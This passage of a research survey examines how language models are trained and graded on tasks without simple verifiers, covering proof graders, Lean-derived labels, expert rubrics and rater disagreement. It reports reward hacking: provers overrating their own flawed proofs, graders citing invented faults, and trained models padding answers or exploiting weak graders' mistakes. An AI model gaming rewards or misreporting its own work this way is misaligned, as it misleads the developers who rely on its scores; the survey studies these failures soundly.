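All of this assumes that better reasoning, meaning the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers, would help with fuzzy tasks if it transferred from mathematics and code. Leike guesses that his team made so little progress because better reasoning wouldn't help with the fuzzy tasks that have labels. Some judgments may depend on knowledge or experience that the model either has or lacks, in which case thinking for longer wouldn't improve them.

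The simplest test is to give one model the same labelled fuzzy tasks with different limits on reasoning length, and do the same with mathematics problems. If accuracy rises with longer reasoning on the mathematics but stays flat on the fuzzy tasks, that supports Leike's view.

Noisy labels could also produce the same flat line. Suppose the task is to pick the better of two research proposals, and the expert labels are right 75 percent of the time. If reasoning raises the model's true accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, its agreement with the labels rises only from 60 to 65 percent, assuming the model and the experts make independent mistakes. If they tend to make the same mistakes, better reasoning could even lower that agreement. The test would therefore work best on finished projects with known results.

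The tasks that have labels may also be unusual. Experts' time is expensive, so people tend to collect labels for judgments that experts can make quickly, which are the least likely to need long reasoning. Researchers could check this by asking experts for a five-minute verdict and then a two-hour verdict on the same proposals. If the slower verdicts are no more accurate, Leike's guess looks right for that task. If they are much more accurate and the model still gains nothing from thinking longer, reasoning does help on that task, and the problem is in the model or its training.

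## Can informal mathematical proofs be graded without a formal checker?

Among tasks that no program can check, writing a proof in ordinary prose probably has the clearest standard of correctness, because a proof either establishes its theorem or doesn't, and experts mostly agree on which. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently marked 48 solutions out of 7 points, and their marks were within one point of each other 85 percent of the time.

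A computer can't run a proof written in prose, so somebody has to read it. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao thought this would hold back training on Olympiad problems. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The article was about an OpenAI model that had just solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). OpenAI had asked three former medallists to grade the proofs.

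### What a formal checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker confirms that every step follows from what came before. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons such proofs are easy to check: every statement has exactly one meaning, and the proof comes in self-contained units that state what they assume and what they conclude. Someone writing a prose proof can say "the other case is similar" and leave the reader to decide whether it is, but in Lean they have to prove that case.

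Translating prose proofs into Lean takes a lot of work because Lean's libraries lack many of the definitions that modern research uses, and someone has to write those first. Barkallah and colleagues estimate that formalising a piece of research takes months or years of expert effort. A person or a model also has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original theorem, since a valid proof of the wrong statement passes the checker.

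Translating proofs into Lean is quickly getting easier. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes new research results from an internal version of its Astra model, which then wrote a Lean version of each argument. But translation hasn't kept up with the number of proofs that models now write. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a Lean version could contain issues.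 Mathematicians will have to read the proofs without one, unless a model can grade them.

### How DeepSeek trained a grader and a prover

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) gives the most detailed public method for grading prose proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws, so they trained a grader first and then used its scores as the reward for training a prover.

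They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score. Its reward is 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|, so a grader that gives 1 to a proof worth 0.5 earns 0.5.

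Under this reward, the grader could give a flawed proof the right low score but justify it with faults that don't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts score the grader's fault reports as well, and trained a second model to do the same. The second model checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiply the grader's reward by the second model's score, so a correct score with invented faults earns nothing. The average quality of the fault reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy, although the second model also measured this improvement.

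The prover had a related weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore paid it for both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-assessment × quality of its fault report)

The accuracy term works like the grader's reward but uses the grader's score instead of the expert's. The table shows the prover's reward if its fault report gets full marks.

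| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting failure always scores higher than bluffing, but a correct proof scores much higher than an admitted failure, so the prover's best strategy is to find and fix the faults in its draft before answering. This depends on the grader, because a flawed proof gets the full 1.00 if both the prover and the grader miss the flaw.

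As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and human marking became slower, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The grader wrote many independent analyses of each proof, and the second check voted on whether each reported fault was real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were upheld, the proof got that score. If no real fault was found, it got a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. Repeated checking catches faults that the grader sometimes misses, but not faults that it always misses.

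The final system solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The system used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem, grading each 64 times, and refining the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts marked the winning proofs.

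Since 2025, models have moved from contest problems to research. In First Proof, a February 2026 challenge with ten research-level questions, models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The mathematician Daniel Litt put the combined total at about eight, but said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". He complained that models bury crucial mistakes in tedious calculations, where they are easy to miss. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

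### Marking schemes

Competition markers usually work from a marking scheme, which lists how many of the 7 points each part of a proof is worth. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tested whether this helps a grader model decide if a proof is correct. (Where experts had marked proofs out of 7, they counted a 6 or 7 as correct, which is easier to predict than the exact mark.)

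A 30-billion-parameter model graded a set of 204 competition proofs, with each grade decided by a majority of five verdicts. Only 23 percent of the proofs it accepted were correct, because it accepted almost everything. Adding a marking scheme raised this to 24 percent, while reinforcement learning on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs raised it to 54 percent. The best grader, which trained without schemes but received one at test time, reached 60 percent while still accepting 95 percent of the correct proofs.

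Mahdavi and colleagues doubt that the training taught the model much mathematics. They also tested it on problems with numerical answers, where they could check whether the solutions it accepted had reached the right number. When the model graded without a grading scheme, training raised the share of accepted solutions with the right answer only from 60 to 63 percent, which is within the noise. They suspect that the model mostly learned to recognise surface signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications.

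A crude rule based on surface features graded proofs correctly 65 percent of the time on a standard test set, more often than GPT-4.1 did. The rule rejected every proof of a problem containing the word "triangle", and accepted any other proof that contained a row of three hyphens. It worked because models often get geometry wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which write more correct proofs than others, often separate sections with hyphens.

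### Using Lean once, to label training data

Training a grader takes many labelled proofs, including wrong ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*ProofVerifier*, 2026) had three models give five verdicts on each proof, kept only the proofs with unanimous verdicts, and had people check samples from each kind of proof. This produced 20,904 labelled proofs with under 100 hours of human work instead of at least 1,200 hours, and the labels agreed with human judgment 94 percent of the time. But keeping only unanimous cases removes the proofs that models find hard to judge, which are the ones a grader most needs to learn from.

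In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) use Lean to label proof steps for training a grader. A model writes a proof in one pass, pairing each prose step with the matching step in Lean, and gets no feedback from the checker. Lean then checks the formal version. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the rest as incorrect. Another model reads the error message and judges whether the mathematics or only the Lean code was wrong, and the researchers drop proofs where only the code was wrong. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human labelling. The grader trains only on the prose, so it doesn't need Lean after training.

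The "incorrect" labels are quite noisy. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to re-examine steps from the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 sound in each class. Most of these steps had been marked incorrect because their Lean version failed for technical reasons.

Training on Lean labels still helped. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same recipe to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on different data, then tested them on several benchmarks. On Hard2Verify, the hand-marked set of Olympiad answers, the untrained model had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected) of 37 percent. The copy trained on human step labels from an older dataset scored 63 percent, and the copy trained on Lean labels scored 73 percent. The copy trained on human labels scored best on a benchmark of short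 solutions similar to its training data. The researchers didn't train a copy on the same proofs with labels from a grader model, so some of the gain may come from practising on proofs rather than from the Lean labels.

They also trained a copy of this small model to solve problems. Its success rate on held-out problems rose from 30 to 47.5 percent, but it got no better at grading proofs.

The Lean-trained grader was only slightly better than random at selecting correct proofs. Given 16 proofs for an IMO-level problem, it picked a correct one 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for a random pick.

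### Splitting the proof into modules

Barkallah and colleagues keep the proof in prose but give it the structure of a formal one. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the conclusions of any modules it depends on are true. In a final call, the model collects the issues it raised and decides which are serious enough to report.

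One example is a proof for a 2024 IMO problem. Early on, the proof shows that a certain set can't contain both a number d and its negative. Later it treats this as implying that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which is a stronger claim. (The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second.) The two passages are far apart in the original, but the rewritten module puts the early result right next to the argument that misuses it, and the checker caught the mistake.

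On Hard2Verify, grading with modules and whole-proof grading both found about 90 percent of the wrong steps over eight runs, but grading with modules produced 28 percent fewer false alarms per proof. The researchers then collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later admitted a specific error. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40 percent of these errors. On 16 proofs from the second round of First Proof, a single run with modules found 66 percent of the errors that human referees had reported, compared with 54 percent for whole-proof grading. About three quarters of the complaints from either method were justified.

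This last test is the most realistic but very small, with 24 errors in all. Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, so the test leaves out research proofs that experts find hard to judge.

### How reliable graders are now

Ospanov and colleagues directly compared grader models with experts in 2026. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors, such as a logical gap or a misapplied theorem, designed to lower the score by a certain number of points. The two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions.

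They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. The table shows results for single attempts, with the reference solution and marking scheme supplied.

| Grader | Agreement with expert marks | Exactly the same mark | Average error in the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
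| Another expert | 0.76 | 58% | 0.1 in either direction |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 38% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 29% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, better of two settings | 0.51 | 28% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 36% | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 17% | +3.1 |

Most models mark too generously, which harms training more than marking too harshly. Taking the most common mark out of 16 attempts raised agreement by only about 5 percent, and no model reached 0.70, a threshold that some educational testers use for automated scoring. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the best agreement was 0.53. This figure is more relevant to new mathematics, which comes with neither.

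Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also built TROJAN, a procedure in which Claude Opus 4.6 plants them. The model receives a correct solution, a marking scheme and a target score, and writes a flawed version that should earn that score. It then criticises and revises its own work until the errors match the target. Experts marked 50 of these proofs, and 83 percent of their marks were within one point of the target.

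Most graders found the hand-made errors slightly harder to catch than the automatically generated ones. Training on the generated errors raised the scores of two smaller models when they had a marking scheme, one from 0.02 to 0.35 and the other from 0.36 to 0.47. Without a scheme, both stayed below 0.1. The training apparently taught them to compare a proof with a reference answer, but not to judge a proof on its own.

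The study doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested some of these, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol each reached about 86 percent balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify. That gives a J of about 0.7 in the formula from *Rate or Fate?*, so the signal is strongly in the right direction on average. But all four commercial models they tested mislabelled the same 26 of 200 proofs on the LeanPRM benchmark. Either the Lean labels are wrong for those proofs, or the models share weaknesses that a prover could learn to exploit.

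### What carries over to other fields

For the memo on charging drivers, DeepSeek's second check could confirm that the traffic figures come from the wrong year, but not that the memo underestimates political opposition, because that is still debatable after someone points it out. Rewarding a model for honest self-assessment has the same limit, because the reward depends on somebody knowing how good the memo is.

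Barkallah and colleagues expect modules to help in other fields that argue from premises to conclusions, such as the empirical sciences. Modules would probably make a memo easier to criticise, but checking each one would not be enough, because a memo can ignore the best alternative to the charge even if every paragraph is sound. In mathematics, if every module is valid and they fit together, the theorem is proved, so nobody has to judge the proof as a whole. One false step breaks a proof until someone repairs it, so it makes sense to reject a proof if any of eight runs finds a real error. But a memo with one wrong figure may still give the right advice, and the same rule would reject nearly every memo.

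Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hope to extend their method to open-ended tasks where some parts can be checked exactly, using test suites for code or simulators for science. An accurate traffic simulator could label the memo's predictions about congestion, but not its claim that shorter journeys are worth the cost to poorer drivers. A grader trained on the predictions might learn something general about careful argument, but LeanPRM shows transfer only from Lean-checked proofs to other proofs.

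DeepSeek was able to drop human labels in its last two rounds of training partly because experts could still check the results and mostly agree on the marks. With policy memos, experts checking a sample might disagree too much to notice that the grader's labels had drifted.

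## Can rubrics written by experts replace a verifier?

Developers now use rubrics to train models on tasks with no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice. A rubric is an expert's list of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A grader model compares each answer with the list. The expert writes the rubric once per question, and the grader can then mark as many answers as training needs. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term back to educational testing.

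### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight. The grader marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a transport expert writes three criteria for the memo on charging drivers. The memo should estimate how much traffic would fall (weight 5), say who would pay the most and how the city could help them (weight 3), and compare the charge with at least one alternative (weight 2).

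| Memo | Traffic estimate (5) | Who pays, and help for them (3) | Alternative (2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Met | Met | 1.0 |
| B | Met | Not met | Met | 0.7 |
| C | Met | Not met | Not met | 0.5 |
| D | Not met | Met | Met | 0.5 |

RLVR is the special case of this formula in which the rubric has one checkable criterion, such as "the final answer is 42", so the weight cancels out and the reward is 1 or 0.

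Partial credit helps training because it lets a rubric rank eight memos that would all fail a pass-or-fail check. But it also lets an answer make up for a serious omission. Memo D has no traffic estimate and still ties with memo C. Yu and colleagues deal with this by labelling some criteria essential and setting the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any of them. If the traffic estimate were essential, memo D would get no reward.

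### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench, a test of medical advice, has the best-known rubrics written by experts. According to Gunjal and colleagues, it contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own criteria written by physicians, for a total of about 48,000 criteria. Licensed clinicians also approved an ideal answer for 4,203 of the conversations. A grader model marks new answers against the physicians' criteria, although physicians don't always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion.

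Having experts write that much is expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had models write most of the rubrics they used for training. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions with reference answers, and had GPT-4o (for medicine) and o3-mini (for science) turn each reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. Some of the rubrics are odd. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") could affect solubility. The reference answer says only that ethanol is better. The rubric has seven criteria, so the model had to make up most of them, and one rewards an explanation of how immulcifiers work.

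The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared three ways of using criteria:

- The grader marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights, as in the memo example.
- The grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10.
- The grader applies the same four general criteria, such as being accurate and concise, to every question.

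Giving one mark after reading the whole rubric worked best, and general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question. The best version scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench than a model trained on one overall mark with no rubric, and up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative, so a 7 percent gain over a score of 35 percent, for example, would be about two and a half points.

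In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared the physicians' rubrics with model-written ones. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall mark | 23.9% |
| One overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
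| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer. The 1.1-point gap between them is probably noise, since what looks like the same model-written setup scored 37.2 percent in another of the paper's comparisons. Much of the gain over a single overall mark also came from the reference answer, which raised the score by 7.8 points without any rubric. So the expert's knowledge clearly matters, but it may not matter whether the expert supplies it as a list of criteria or as one good answer.

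The test has the same weakness as Su and colleagues' experiment with exam questions, because the same model, here GPT-4o-mini, gave the rewards in training and graded the answers on HealthBench.

### What the criteria leave out

A rubric scores only the qualities and faults that its writers thought to include. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions, with GPT-OSS-120B, a strong model, as the grader, then asked three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to compare the answers from before and after training.

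When the three judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions. But when they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

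The likely cause is that most criteria reward an answer for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6 percent went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

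The memo rubric has the same flaw. Adding a paragraph that compares the charge with a new tram line could raise Memo C's reward from 0.5 to 0.7, even if the comparison were wrong. The criterion only requires a comparison, and no criterion penalises length.

The obvious fix is to add penalties, which is hard to do well because an expert can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. HealthBench's physicians put more weight on penalties than the model-written rubrics did, but 76.1 percent of their weight still went to things an answer should include. Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics contained "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes, but removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 percent. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter.

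The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment were all models, so it doesn't show that physicians would prefer the untrained model's answers. The judges may also dislike long answers, since conciseness fell the most. But the rise in false claims is harder to dismiss. The researchers ran each setup once, and they report only a correlation between inclusion criteria and worse answers.

Training on rubrics doesn't always lead to padded answers either. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on 402 prompts with complex instructions, using an average of 7.4 expert-selected criteria per prompt. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then fell. On held-out prompts, answers got 33 percent shorter while the number with full marks rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Criteria for following instructions may leave less room for padding than criteria for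 medical advice, because extra text can break an instruction. But the run was tiny, and the rubric was the only measure of quality.

Another approach is to write new criteria as the answers change. Jia and colleagues have a model compare two answers to the same question and write criteria about how they differ, under a fixed set of general principles. The grader then scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (worse) to 2 (better). With weights of 5, 3 and 2 and scores of 1, −2 and 0, the weighted average is (5 − 6 + 0)/10 = −0.1, so the first answer is slightly worse. To save computation, they compare every answer in a group with a single reference answer, which takes 7 comparisons for a group of eight instead of 28 for every pair. A padded answer would differ from a concise one mainly in its padding, so this method might catch it, while a fixed rubric can't unless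 its author expected padding. According to *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a system called DR Tulu also changes its rubrics during training, to include newly discovered information. In both cases, a model still has to recognise a new fault before it can write a criterion about it.

### When the grader marks criteria wrongly

A rubric breaks one hard judgment into several easier ones, which should help weak graders most. Gunjal and colleagues found some evidence for this. Using a rubric raised the trained model's score from 22.0 to 26.7 percent with a 7-billion-parameter grader, and from 25.3 to 27.9 percent with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

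But a weak grader makes many mistakes, and the model learns to exploit them during training. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical and science experiments with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. It agreed with the panel of three leading models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, compared with 92 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the grader had just started to mark as met and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

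| Training grader | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

So by the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. On HealthBench, this model peaked at training step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, for both training and testing, so some of their 31 percent gain may be false too. Some of it is probably real, because even Mahmoud and colleagues' model trained with the weak grader kept three quarters of its peak gain on HealthBench.

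The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 percent of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the grader accepted an answer with only some of them. The memo criterion about who loses and how to help them is prone to this mistake, because a memo could name the losers without saying how to help them. In another 35 percent, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic instead of the specific claim.

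GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was almost the same. This suggests that graders share blind spots, and that a better grader makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. The panel could share some of these blind spots too, and the figures are probably underestimates because they count only unanimous rejections.

An expert can avoid some of these mistakes by splitting a criterion that asks for two things into two criteria. Yu and colleagues prevent others by using a program to check times and numbers. In their image tasks, they also hide the image from the grader, which might otherwise work out the right answer from it and credit a response that never stated that answer.

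Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that doesn't need a panel. They show the trained model the rubric, have it write ten answers to a question, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training grader's score kept rising until the end or close to it. Developers could use this signal to decide when to stop training. But it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, because it only measures how closely the model follows the rubric.

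### Vague questions produce vague criteria

How well a rubric works also depends on the question. "Explain machine learning" has so many good answers that nobody could list what they should all contain, so a rubric for it ends up with vague criteria like "gives an accurate explanation". The grader then has to decide what is accurate, which is the judgment the rubric was supposed to supply. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with criteria that contain the knowledge needed to apply them, such as "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". Different graders agreed more on the specific criteria (an average kappa of 0.72) than on the vague ones (0.61), although only 59 of the 5,386 criteria tested were vague.

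Narrowing a question can make its rubric useless for training. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model rewrote this to ask for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and the rubric then tested whether answers gave the guideline's figure and credited it. All four sample answers failed all six criteria, so the rubric gave no useful signal for training. Zhang and colleagues first collect the main points from several strong models' answers, then write a scenario that a good answer can only resolve by using one or two of them. In their version, a sports doctor reviews a powerlifter with an unusually high testosterone reading. Ten of the thirteen criteria in the new rubric separated good answers from bad ones, including one about ruling out natural causes.

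To write the criteria, they compare a stronger model's answer with one from the model they are training, and look for what the weaker answer lacks. They keep only questions on which the model in training meets 20 to 50 percent of the criteria, to avoid questions that are too easy or too hard for it.

They tested a 32-billion-parameter model on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, where a judge compares pairs of answers. The model scored 71.0 before training, 68.6 after training with rubrics for the original, vague questions, and 76.5 after training with rubrics for the rewritten ones. When they reworded the questions without narrowing them, it scored 67.1.

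A policy memo task about a named city with known traffic figures and a fixed budget would be much easier to mark than "should cities charge drivers?" But a good adviser has to work out which facts matter before anyone has selected them, and a model trained only on tasks like the first would never practise that.

### Results on tests that aren't rubrics

A model trained on rubrics should do better on a test graded with rubrics, since it has practised including what graders look for. Results from other kinds of test are more informative, and several studies report them.

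Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used very little expert time in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, wanted a model that rewrites users' questions so that a search engine finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: keep the meaning, name the key people and things, be specific, and be well formed. The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of how highly the search engine ranked passages containing the answer.

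Without rewriting, the top three search results contained the answer for 71.9 percent of questions. Training on the automatic measure alone left this unchanged, and adding the rubric raised it to 74.0 percent. The paper's headline gain of "up to 6%" compares the rubric with a pass-or-fail reward, which produced a model that scored 68.0 percent, worse than no rewriting. The pass-or-fail reward distinguished between the eight attempts in only 6.5 percent of groups, compared with 41.4 percent for the automatic measure alone and about 44 percent with the rubric added. The rubric therefore added little variation to the reward, and its benefit probably came from guiding training in a better direction. The test used general questions with known answers, not financial ones.

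The table compares these results with those of the other studies. Changes are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Study | On tests that use rubrics or model judges | On tests with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | HealthBench: up to 31% better (relative) | GPQA-Diamond: up to 7% better (relative) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chinese legal reasoning: +8.9 | Reasoning about stories: +4.3; following format rules: −1.7 |
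| Bansal and colleagues | Answer quality: +1.2 over the automatic measure alone | Answer in top three results: +2.1 over no rewriting |
| Yu and colleagues | None | Average of 15 image benchmarks: +0.8 to +1.7 over RLVR |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | With the rubric, the trained model wins 85.8% of comparisons; without it, the untrained model wins 78.4% | None |

On tests with known answers, the results are mostly positive but the gains are small. Zhang and colleagues' 4.3-point gain on reasoning about stories is the most encouraging, because a program marked the answers and the model had trained only on general instructions. Their other training methods moved that score by less than a point, except for one whose answers ran over the length limit, so the gain is unlikely to be pure chance, though they ran each method only once. Yu and colleagues chose the best saved version of each model by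 its average score on the same 15 benchmarks they used to compare the methods, which inflates both methods' scores and makes a difference of about one point hard to interpret. Some of those benchmarks also used a model to decide whether an open-ended answer matched the correct one.

These studies show that rubric rewards can teach skills beyond satisfying a rubric. But they measured those skills on tests with known answers, which a verifier could have marked, so they don't show that rubrics can replace a verifier on tasks that have none. For advice and other open-ended work, the evidence comes from rubrics and model judges, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the same judges can reverse their verdict when they aren't given the rubric.

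A better test would replace those judges with people. Physicians who had never seen the rubric could compare medical answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. A second group could write new criteria after reading the trained model's answers, to catch faults the rubric's writers hadn't foreseen. If the answers from after training did better in both comparisons, that would be good evidence that rubrics can stand in for a verifier in medicine. The question would be harder to settle for policy memos, because two experts on road charging might write rubrics that reward memos with opposite conclusions.

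## What should a model learn from when experts disagree?

Two transport experts can disagree about a memo on road charging for several reasons, and a developer's best response depends on the reason. One expert may have made a careless error, such as misreading a traffic table. The experts may differ in information, if only one knows that a similar charge elsewhere pushed traffic into the suburbs, or in skill, if one is better at reading such evidence. Or they may differ in values, agreeing on every forecast but disagreeing about whether shorter journeys are worth the cost to poorer drivers.

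Averaging more opinions reduces the effect of careless errors. When experts differ in information or skill, it is better to give more weight to the better-informed or more skilled expert, or to let the experts talk to each other. None of these methods settles a difference in values.

Raters also disagree because the question is unclear and each makes a different assumption. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates vague instructions, which a developer can rewrite, from items that don't contain enough information for anyone to judge.

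Careless error seems to be a minor cause of disagreement in ordinary training data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which three to five people compared each pair of chatbot answers. The raters were split on 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. The researchers read samples of these splits and found that errors in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 percent of them, and different tastes in length in 38 and 44 percent. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth. Experts judging policy memos may differ for other reasons, but the study shows that a developer can't assume disagreement is noise.

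### What averaging can do

Suppose three raters are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 34.3 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. But experts who trained at the same schools and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and then extra raters add less:

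effective number of independent raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of n raters have an average correlation of r, the raters are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten raters with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7 independent raters. As n grows, this value approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.3 no number of raters is worth more than about 3.3 independent ones.

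Grader models have the same problem, so nine of them can be worth only about two independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine models was 0.391, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree. Varying the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

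Measuring r directly requires tasks with known answers. For policy memos, a developer would have to estimate r from similar tasks and hope that the estimate applies.

### Giving better raters more weight

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for estimating how reliable each rater is from patient records, without knowing the right answers. It starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates each rater's error rate against that guess, uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle.

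Suppose Ann is right about 90 percent of memos, and Bob and Carl are each right about 60 percent. If their errors are independent, Ann agrees with each of the others 58 percent of the time, while Bob and Carl agree with each other only 52 percent of the time. If each person does better than chance and is as accurate on good memos as on bad ones, these agreement rates are enough to calculate each person's accuracy.

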